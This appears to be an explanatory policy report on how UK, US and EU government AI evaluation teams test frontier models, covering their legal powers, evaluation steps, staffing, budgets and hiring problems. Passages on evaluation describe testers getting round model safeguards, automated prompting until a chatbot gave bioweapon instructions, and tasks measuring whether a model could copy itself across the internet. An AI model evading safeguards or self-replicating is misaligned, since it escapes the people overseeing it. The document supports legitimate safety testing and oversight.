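# How Government AI Evaluation Teams Work With Few Staff and Many Outside Partners

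## What do government AI evaluation teams do, and where does the labour go?

Government AI evaluation teams are public bodies that test advanced AI models and report their findings to ministers, officials and the companies that build the models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. The teams concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on dangers governments already deal with, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The three main teams are in London, Washington and Brussels, and have quite different legal powers.

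### The three bodies and their legal basis

The British government launched the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and it called its work a "secondary check" and left release decisions to developers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Giving it that power would take legislation.

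The American counterpart is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also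 assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

The EU AI Office is the only one of the three with enforcement powers. The European Commission set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024, months before the AI Act entered into force. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the office is the only authority that supervises providers of general-purpose models across the Union. It can request evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's global annual turnover.

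These differences matter most before a model's release, when the British and American teams can access it only if the developer agrees. The teams don't need consent to evaluate open-weight models, which anyone can download. NIST lists several Chinese open-weight models that its center has evaluated, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The team must first agree with the developer on which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and who will see the results. Pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the developer releases a model, gives the developer time to fix problems but puts the testers on the developer's timetable. Accounts differ on how much the testers learn about the model itself. UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained, according to a New York Times report carried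 as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), whereas the institute's own description claims privileged access to developers' "development approaches". Agreeing access takes negotiators, lawyers and security staff, and a contractor can hardly replace them, because the developer is dealing with a government. Allies can share the benefit, though. The AI Security Institute announced in April 2024 that the British and American institutes would test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff.

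Next the team chooses a risk and works out how a model could contribute to it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name, calls this risk modelling. It involves tracing a path from a capability, such as writing certain kinds of code, to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The path determines what the test should look like. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as though an inexperienced person wrote them, and the testers may take them from recorded conversations with such people. This step requires people who know how criminals, hackers and weapons programmes operate. Much of that knowledge is secret, so other government agencies are well placed to help. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* says that the National Cyber Security Centre helps to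 identify scenarios for cyberattacks, and that the Home Office and law enforcement help to model crime. Outside academics can propose risks and criticise the risk models, but they cannot check them against intelligence.

Then someone has to build the tasks. The simplest are questions with a marking scheme, or rubric, that a subject expert writes. Others have the model act as an agent, a system that uses software tools over many steps. UK AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. A computer can do the scoring because finding the text proves success. For larger dangers, the team breaks the capability into parts. For example, to study whether a model could copy itself across the internet, UK AISI built 50 tasks, some with mock websites and networks. Some capabilities are too dangerous to test directly,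 so the team needs a harmless substitute and evidence from experts that the substitute measures the right thing.

Building tasks requires biologists, chemists and security specialists to work with engineers. It is among the easiest steps to outsource because task writers don't need access to the unreleased model. In 2023, the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into discrete tasks for UK AISI. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test that came out of a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The main complication is protecting held-out tests, whose questions are kept private so that models can't be trained on them. Each outside writer is one more person who has seen the questions. UK AISI published AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, but kept some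 tasks private for its own pre-deployment work. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation similarly grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

A model that fails a task may have had poor instructions or the wrong tools. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out its full ability. Testers rewrite the prompts, adjust settings such as how varied the answers are, train the model further on similar material, get round its safeguards, and build software that lets it browse, keep files or check its own work. They do this on one set of tasks and measure on another, because using the same tasks for both would overstate the model's ability. The more common risk is understating it. UK AISI admitted in its early lessons that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated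 attacker could. Elicitation takes experienced machine-learning engineers. Outsiders can invent techniques on public models, and UK AISI adopts methods from academic papers and collaborators, but fitting them to an unreleased model requires access to that model.

Running the tests is more mechanical. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers run each test many times. They need somewhere safe to execute untrusted code, a way to log and pay for calls to the developer's servers, and a lot of computing power. Every team that attempts serious evaluation has tended to build this infrastructure from scratch, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (June 2026). Outside help with this work is plentiful. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, the institute's free testing software. Apollo Research, which was a nonprofit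 evaluator during its early work with the institute, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months.

The three tiers of testing in UK AISI's early lessons give some idea of where the time goes, though they were an ideal that the institute was still piloting. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, the team adds tailored elicitation and some probing by experts, which takes another week or two. The top tier adds full expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model in an open-ended way, and can take several weeks. Software speeds up this work but does not replace the specialists. The New York Times reporter watched four of them at UK AISI use an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon.

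The top tier may also include an uplift study, which uses human participants to measure how much a model improves a person's performance on a task beyond what that person could do without it. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such studies as evaluations in the style of randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the AI and the researchers compare the groups. A pilot by the nonprofit evaluator METR, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), shows how much time participants can spend. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up one piece of software, with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 reached in about 4.4 hours what the others reached in eight. The pilot covered a single task and compared only the two models, so it did not measure performance without AI. Universities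 and research firms can recruit participants and run such trials if they have the necessary access and choose tasks that are not themselves harmful. UK AISI considers the studies too slow to cover every domain of concern.

After running the tests, evaluators read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of the American center's duties in 2026, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning. This can reveal that a model passed by using brute force, or failed because the question was wrong. Testers also have to check the marking, because other AI models grade many of the open-ended answers and those grades must be calibrated against scores from human experts. The reader needs to understand both the subject and the ways in which models go wrong. Contractors can do some of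 this work, but a transcript of a successful attack can be as sensitive as the attack itself. UK AISI has been developing automated tools to do some of the reading.

Writing up results is partly statistical work, because the team has to say how uncertain a score is and whether to compare it with the performance of an expert, a novice or last year's model. Consistent practices for this are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on which the American center took public comment until March 2026. The team must also decide what to leave out. In a piece summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for being open about purpose and method while withholding weapons-related data and techniques for defeating safeguards.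 An outside statistician can review a draft, but the agency must take responsibility for the conclusion.

Finally, the team briefs people who can act on its findings. It tells developers about weaknesses, which they try to fix, sometimes returning with a new version for the team to attack. Officials need a shorter account, often quickly. UK AISI released findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. Briefing is the hardest step to delegate, because a minister will want to question someone who knows the test and can see classified material. IFP reports that briefings to American policymakers are infrequent because there are too few experts to give them.

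### What carries over to the next model

IFP expects finished test suites to run "for many years" before they need major updates, so an agency could assign most of its engineers to building suites at first and move them to running tests later. That looks optimistic for capability tests. Models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions that the British institute tried rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and a test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish between them. Questions that leak or appear in public may also end up in training data. The tests' supporting software will probably last longer than the questions.

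Most of the other work must be repeated for each model. The team negotiates access, repeats the elicitation, runs the tests and reads a fresh set of transcripts. UK AISI's agenda describes reworking its elicitation techniques "at pace" for new models in the limited time before release, because a set-up that suited one model may limit its successor's performance. An old model may also need retesting if its developer adds web search or if someone publishes a better way of turning it into an agent. Building tasks therefore takes a lot of labour at the start and periodic repairs afterwards, while elicitation and transcript-reading recur with each release. Those two steps are also among the harder ones to give to outside partners.

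### Kinds of outside help

An outside partner is any person or body not employed by the testing agency that does part of its evaluation work. The main kinds of help are:

- paid contractors;
- unpaid research partners, for instance under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), such as the one between CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined;
- seconded staff, on loan from universities or other parts of government;
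- other agencies with their own expertise, such as the US Department of Energy;
- allied governments;
- open competitions;
- public comment on draft methods, which CAISSI is inviting until 22 February 2027 on its guidance for uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Such help can affect both the coverage and the credibility of a team's tests. Coverage is the share of relevant models, versions, risks and conditions that a team tests, and how thoroughly it tests them. Credibility is how much reason others have to believe a finding, given who produced it, how, and under what pressures. Improving one can reduce the other. A firm that writes chemistry questions for a government widens coverage, but if it also sells services to the developer whose model is being tested, readers have a reason to examine the questions more closely. Secrecy involves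 a similar trade-off. UK AISI keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating them in full.

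## How many people do these teams have, and how many would the work need?

UK AISI, the largest of the three teams, has just over 100 technical staff, meaning researchers and engineers who build, run or analyse evaluations. The EU AI Office's safety unit has a little over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. CAISI publishes no headcount, but its budget probably couldn't pay for more than about 45 people. Two American policy groups estimate that CAISI would need a technical staff roughly the size of UK AISI's, or somewhat larger, to do its job fully.

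### Current staff and budgets

The best source for the British figure is the July 2026 annual report to Parliament from the AI Security Institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). It states that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute gives the same staff figure on its website, where an earlier version of the text said "over 30". It lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the whole organisation must be larger. Press reports in April 2026 put the total at about 250, but the institute gives no total on that page. A month later, a New York Times report in The Star gave "roughly 100 employees", probably because the figure for technical staff was mistaken for the total.

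The government's Spending Review of June 2025 set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The department's research budget plan, DSIT (2025), divides that sum into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, after £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations", but the budget falls 9% in cash terms in 2026/27 and then stays flat for three years, during which inflation would reduce its value further. DSIT warns that it may move money between years and programmes, so the figures are only a guide. The Star's figure of £360 million in government backing must be a total over several years, since the plan for 2025/26 to 2029/30 adds up to £306 million.

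The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*). She was answering a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked how many officials were working on advanced models, after Anthropic's Mythos raised doubts about the EU's technical capacity. A majority of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which means at least 21 people. Some of them may spend their time on supervision and paperwork instead of testing.

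Reports from 2026 put the American center's budget at either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count part of a loan. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, and that the center had received the same in each of the two years before. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. IFP reaches $15 million by adding half of the loan to the appropriation. In November 2026, after the loan period had ended, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), gave only the $10 million. Unless some of the loan was left over or new money had arrived,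 the center began the 2027 fiscal year with a third less than it had the year before.

The choice of figure also explains why comparisons with Britain vary. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, which covers AI policy, puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. That matches £66 million, or $88 million at about $1.33 to the pound, against $15 million. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which matches $10 million against the £60 million planned for 2026/27.

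| Body | Technical staff | Total staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 (July 2026, DSIT) | About 250 (April 2026, press reports only) | £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million planned for 2026/27 (DSIT) |
| EU AI Office | Most of the 40-plus people in the safety unit (before August 2026, Pisonero Hernández) | Over 140 (same reply) | — |
| CAISSI | Not published | Not published; probably 25 to 45 in July 2026 (inferred below) | $10 million (November 2026, ABC News); $15 million in fiscal 2026 with the loan (IFP) |

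### How large is the American center?

Transformer reported that UK AISI had "more than three times" the American center's staff, but did not specify which UK headcount it used. If the ratio is between three and four, the American center would have 25 to 33 people if UK AISI had 100, and 63 to 83 if it had 250.

The higher range is unlikely given the center's budget. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and facilities. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people if the center spent nothing on computing or contractors, and $10 million would pay for 28. The center could have 63 or more people only if most of them cost much less than IFP assumes, or if someone else paid them. Some may be on loan from other agencies or paid from other NIST budgets, and neither calculation would include them. A range of 25 to 45 people for the summer of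 2026 is consistent with both the ratio and the budget. The Associated Press has since reported departures but didn't say how many.

Transformer describes the center's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, and Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. But the center has only 25 to 45 people to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models, standards and briefings. If it has 35 people and a quarter of them handle management, agreements and policy, about 26 are left for the technical work in all of those fields.

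### IFP's estimate: $84 million

IFP published its estimate in May 2026, shortly after the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It collected the tasks the Trump administration had given the center in its July 2025 AI Action Plan and in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement of the center, and sorted them into four workstreams. To estimate how many staff each workstream would need, IFP talked to members of leading evaluation organisations and looked at staffing at bodies such as UK AISI.

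To estimate the cost of an employee, IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest grade (GS-15) on the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, because NIST's internal running costs, including salaries, are 1.78 times its salary bill, and gets about $351,000. Dividing the sum for each workstream by $350,000 gives an approximate number of people, assuming all the money goes on staff at the standard rate.

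| Item | Cost | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Distribute findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| *Subtotal* | *$52.0 million* | *149* |
| Leadership and support staff (implied) | $12.7 million | 36 |
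| Other overhead, 10% of staff costs | $6.5 million | — |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs plus overhead | $7.1 million | — |
| Computing, 8% of staff costs plus overhead | $5.7 million | — |
| **Total** | **$84 million** | **185** |

The four workstream sums and the percentages are IFP's. The other entries come from working backwards from its $84 million total. IFP describes six to ten technical employees for each support employee, which for 149 people would mean 15 to 25 support staff and a total of $74 million to $79 million. But reaching $84 million takes about 36 support staff, or one for every four people in the workstreams. The ratios may apply to separate support teams. One team at six to one and another at ten to one would make 40 support staff and bring the total to about $85 million. Across these cases, IFP's "equipped" center would employ between 165 and 190 people.

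Not all of them would test models. The two workstreams on developing and running evaluations account for about 109 people, including some who would write standards or study how other countries use AI. Most of the 29 in the fourth workstream would work on diplomacy and industry relations. IFP seems to want around 120 technical staff in the sense used here, slightly more than UK AISI has.

IFP also priced a "limited" center at $26 million. With the same proportions, that would pay for about 57 people, about 46 of them in the four workstreams. This center would run core tests on new American and foreign models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber vulnerabilities, propaganda and backdoors. It would also set baseline standards and meet outside groups twice a year. It would have little capacity to advise the intelligence agencies on what to collect, and none to run hackathons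 or work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The larger center would run a wider set of tests more often.

### Testing the assumptions

Pay affects the estimate most, because staff account for more than three-quarters of the total. IFP acknowledges that its flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Its midpoint salary for technical staff happens to be almost exactly the most that UK AISI pays anyone below its senior leaders, £145,000 (about $195,000). That is generous by British standards but very low compared with pay at AI companies. If the average salary had to rise to $250,000, the $52 million for the four workstreams would pay for about 116 people instead of 149. IFP may also count some overhead twice, since its multiplier of 1.8 already covers internal running costs and IFP then adds another 10%.

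British spending gives a second check. If UK AISI really has about 250 people, its £66 million in spending came to roughly $350,000 per person, including grants to outside researchers. IFP's equivalent figure is about $454,000, including contractors and computing. At the British rate, $84 million would employ around 240 people. But that rate somewhat understates British spending per person, because UK AISI also has priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, which its own budget does not appear to cover.

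IFP's allowance for computing is probably too small, or at least too rigid. It rises with the number of employees, but a center with 50 staff would pay as much as one with 150 to run the same tests on the same model. The cost depends on how many models the center tests, how often it repeats each test and how long the tasks are. Testing an agent on a task that takes many hours uses far more computing than asking a model a list of questions.

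The staff numbers also depend on IFP's expectation that finished test suites will last for years. If the suites don't last, most of the 70 people in the second workstream will have to keep building tests, and few will be free to join the 39 who run evaluations. The staffing estimate would then be too low for the amount of testing IFP describes.

IFP's estimate also depends on a good deal of outside help. IFP assumes that the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security will share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear tests, so the center can hire fewer people. It assigns few staff to general capability tests because companies already do them well. It calls hidden backdoors and resistance to attack an open research problem, and writes that staff for this work "could scale much further" before extra people stopped being useful. It still keeps the number low because much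 of that research can take place outside government. The center would therefore need 149 people if its partners did their part, and more if it had to do everything itself.

UK AISI's record is the closest thing to a practical test of how many staff the work needs. Since its launch in November 2023, it has tested more than 30 models, or about one a month, while its technical staff grew from a handful to over 100. It also did a lot of other research, so it could presumably have tested more models if it had done nothing else. IFP wants its center to assess all models regularly, whether open or proprietary, American or foreign. A technical staff of 120 probably couldn't do that in the depth UK AISI attempts, so even the larger center would have to choose which models to test in depth.

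The number of frontier models does not depend on the size of the government that tests them, so a small country has to spend a larger share of its budget than a large one to get the same answers. One of IFP's comparisons is weak for this reason. IFP calculates that the center would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

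### The "CAISI+" estimate

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, published an earlier proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, around the middle of 2025. The memo, by a fellow on a part-time policy programme, calls for an enlarged center called "CAISI+" that would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. It estimates a set-up cost of $155 million to $275 million and an operating budget of $67 million to $155 million a year.

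The memo would assign 40–60% of staff to technical research, 25–35% to security operations (including red-teaming), 10–15% to policy and 15–20% to support. These shares are only approximate, since their midpoints add up to 110%. If researchers and security specialists together make up about three-quarters of the staff, 80 to 150 technical employees would mean a total of roughly 110 to 200 people.

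| | IFP, limited | IFP, equipped | CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $26 million | $84 million | $67–155 million |
| Set-up cost | None given | None given | $155–275 million |
| Technical staff | Under 46 | About 120 | 80–150 |
| Total staff | About 57 | 165–190 | About 110–200 |
| Annual cost per technical employee | Over $0.57 million | About $0.7 million | $0.8–1.0 million |

*The staff numbers for IFP and the total for CAISI+ are derived from the sums and shares above.*

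The staff estimates overlap almost completely, but the facilities differ greatly. The Federation of American Scientists wants the center to be able to hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because some tests require access to its internal workings. A foreign government might try to steal the weights, and some tests would involve secret data on nuclear weapons design. Its memo therefore proposes a core facility cut off from outside networks and built to withstand attacks by states. The facility would have 128 to 512 advanced chips, a modest number compared with the 16,000 that trained Meta's Llama 3.1. Security would account for much of the expense and the delay.

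IFP's roughly $5.7 million for computing would not pay for such a place. Whether the center needs one depends on its duties. It is now mandated to lead unclassified evaluations, and for most of those it can send prompts to a model on the developer's own servers. The CAISI+ proposal would also have the center give emergency warnings directly to the president and the National Security Council, a duty IFP does not include. A government that wants those services would have to pay the higher amount.

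Both groups want a bigger center, and neither based its estimate on a count of models, tests per model and hours per test. Their agreement on staff numbers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both had UK AISI in mind as a benchmark. Still, the estimates give an order of magnitude: to do everything its government has asked of it, CAISSI would need roughly four to six times the staff it probably has and several times its current funding.

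Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that the EU AI Office in Brussels have at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). That is almost four times the size of the office's safety unit, although other units may already do some of the supervision. The office's duties differ from those in London because it must also demand documents, negotiate commitments and defend fines. Christoph adds that independent experts able to assess frontier models are even scarcer, which limits how far the office could make up the difference by hiring outside evaluators. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would have given the office more systems to supervise in the form it had in May 2026.

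### Funding decisions in Washington

The White House requested $27 million for the center in fiscal 2027, with an $11 million base and $16 million for expansion. The new money was for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. It is almost exactly what IFP's limited version would cost. IFP considers the request inadequate because the administration drew it up before Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared.

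In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, double the regular appropriation but $7 million less than the president's request. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

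Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a draft he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise that amount. Accounts differ on why the June bill did not include the same figure. Two sources told Transformer that a procedural rule had stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Under that rule, a bill may not exceed a funding ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations, which was then $20 million. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered a $100 million amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

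The two versions may describe the same event. Members of Congress sometimes offer an amendment that they know cannot pass, speak in its favour and withdraw it. The difference between the versions matters because appropriators can raise a ceiling, while doubt about the right amount calls for a better estimate. The amendment had at least some support from the other party, as Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for it.

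At a hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" and linked the money to the difficulty of recruiting testers. By August, OpenAI had also urged policymakers to increase the center's funding, according to the Associated Press. But on 8 November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the agency still put the center's allocation at $10 million.

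At IFP's rates, including its allowances for support staff, contractors and computing, these sums would employ roughly the following numbers of people:

| Annual funding | Where the figure comes from | Approximate total staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Regular appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 |
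| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped center | 185 |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act and Obernolte's amendment | 220 |

The executive branch could increase the center's funding without waiting for new appropriations. IFP points to the account that pays for NIST's laboratories, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. Raising the center's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 6% of the account. That is feasible in theory, but other NIST laboratories would lose the money, and IFP does not say which of their projects should stop. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, usually worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for equipment or a short period of building tests, but it would be poorly suited to permanent salaries.

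### Funding decisions in London

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to about $161 million, which is 16 times CAISI's yearly appropriation. The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats.

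HM Treasury did not specify what period the £120 million covers, so its effect on the annual budget is uncertain. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual budget to £100 million. If it also covered 2026/27, it would add £30 million a year. Either way, the planned cut would become a substantial rise. UK AISI's total spending in 2025/26 was about £660,000 per member of technical staff. At that rate, the new money would support another 45 to 60 researchers and engineers, if the institute could find them and did not spend the money on grants or computing instead.

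## Why is it hard to hire and keep evaluators?

Government evaluators on all three teams earn far less than they could at an AI company. Washington and Brussels have recruited more slowly than London for other reasons. In Brussels, slow procedures and a preference for European citizens have made hiring harder. In Washington, the government froze hiring and the center has repeatedly lost its leader.

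### Pay

The general federal pay scale in Washington reaches $195,200 (in 2025), which almost equals the £145,000 maximum at UK AISI for staff below its senior leaders. The EU AI Office offers less, with job postings that showed salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (about September 2025). EU staff pay very little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than these figures suggest.

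Transformer reports that technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars. A package of $1 million is about five times the British or American maximum and eight times the top of the Brussels range. Employees who hold shares can gain much more. According to The Star, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was approaching a possible $900 billion by May 2026.

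Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the EU's salaries would count as good in almost any other sector. They are also decent by academic standards, so the office can compete with universities for researchers, but it will struggle to attract the experienced machine-learning engineers that elicitation requires. Lynne Parker, a former deputy US chief technology officer, described a similar shortage in the American government and blamed much higher wages at private labs, according to Lawfare.

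Nonprofits compete for the same people and don't have to follow government pay scales. Peter Wallich was a senior AI risk adviser at UK AISI and now works for the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers.

The American center is smaller than UK AISI mainly because its budget could not cover many more people. Pay explains little of the difference, since the maximum salaries are about equal. It may explain more of the difference between UK AISI and the EU AI Office. At least two people left the EU AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, although they may have had reasons other than pay.

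### Hiring rules

Hiring in Brussels takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. (The institute campaigns to reduce risks from AI and donates to Transformer's publisher.) Commission staff must normally be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, which narrows the field further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this balance is an unspoken political wish, not a formal requirement. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that few AI specialists are European nationals, and that those in demand often move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

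UK AISI can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, is American. But in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich explains that long and restrictive security clearance procedures can prevent experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. The institute could therefore hire someone who is very good at attacking models but can't discuss the results with the intelligence officials who need them.

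Wallich also thinks that name-blind recruitment and standardised assessment panels, both intended to make hiring fair, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. This is plausible in a field where a candidate's best qualification may be a well-known paper or piece of software, which a recruiter can't credit to an anonymous applicant. Once people have joined, rigid promotion structures can frustrate them. Wallich gives no figures for how many candidates or staff the institute has lost for these reasons.

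### The EU's search for a lead scientific adviser

The European Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser to its AI Office in November and December 2024. The adviser would focus particularly on testing and evaluating general-purpose models and work closely with the safety unit. Dozens of people applied, but the Commission had not chosen anyone by May 2025, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The post was still empty around September, after the rules for general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August. The safety unit also had no head then.

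Dozens of people applied, so a lack of interest can't have been the problem, though few of them may have been qualified. The Commission wanted a European if possible. EU rules allow institutions to employ foreigners under certain conditions, but when the Commission appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief economist for competition in 2023, she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from President Macron of France.

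In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel had urged the Commission not to fill the post with an existing official. They thought it very unlikely that any EU institution already employed a suitable scientist, and noted that such a person could earn six or seven figures at a leading AI company. They worried most about later recruitment, because good scientists are less likely to join an office without a well-qualified leader.

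The office did fill less senior posts. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI.

### Cuts and changes of leadership in Washington

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, left in February 2025, writing that she was confident its future was "bright" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". In early March, NIST fired far fewer people than that. It dismissed 73 probationary employees, who were easier to fire because they were new to their jobs, and 42 of them worked on semiconductor programmes. None were technical staff, according to Axios (2025).

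NIST lost many more people over the rest of the year. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, used federal personnel data to show that the agency lost more than 700 people and shrank by 17%. Only about 80 left through the deferred resignation programme, which kept paying employees for months after they agreed to go, and the data show no formal layoffs at NIST. Most of the others presumably resigned or retired in the ordinary way. Replacing them was difficult because the government had frozen hiring in January 2025, and the freeze was still in force more than a year later.

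The clearest evidence of the effect of these losses comes from another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory. It lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The manager of its programme for checking encryption products said his team had reduced its backlog "in spite of the loss" but would have done much better with the people who had gone.

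The AI center did not necessarily lose staff at the same rate. The laboratory's director said that critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities would get adequate resources, so the center may have avoided the deepest cuts.

The center's leadership became less stable in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and replaced him within days. According to the department's account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department decided to "move in a different direction". The trade publication MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The department did not give a reason for its decision, so the two accounts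 are compatible.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department had introduced Fall in April as "the next Director". Rozen reported for Reuters that the department gave no reason for his departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, the center still had no permanent director.

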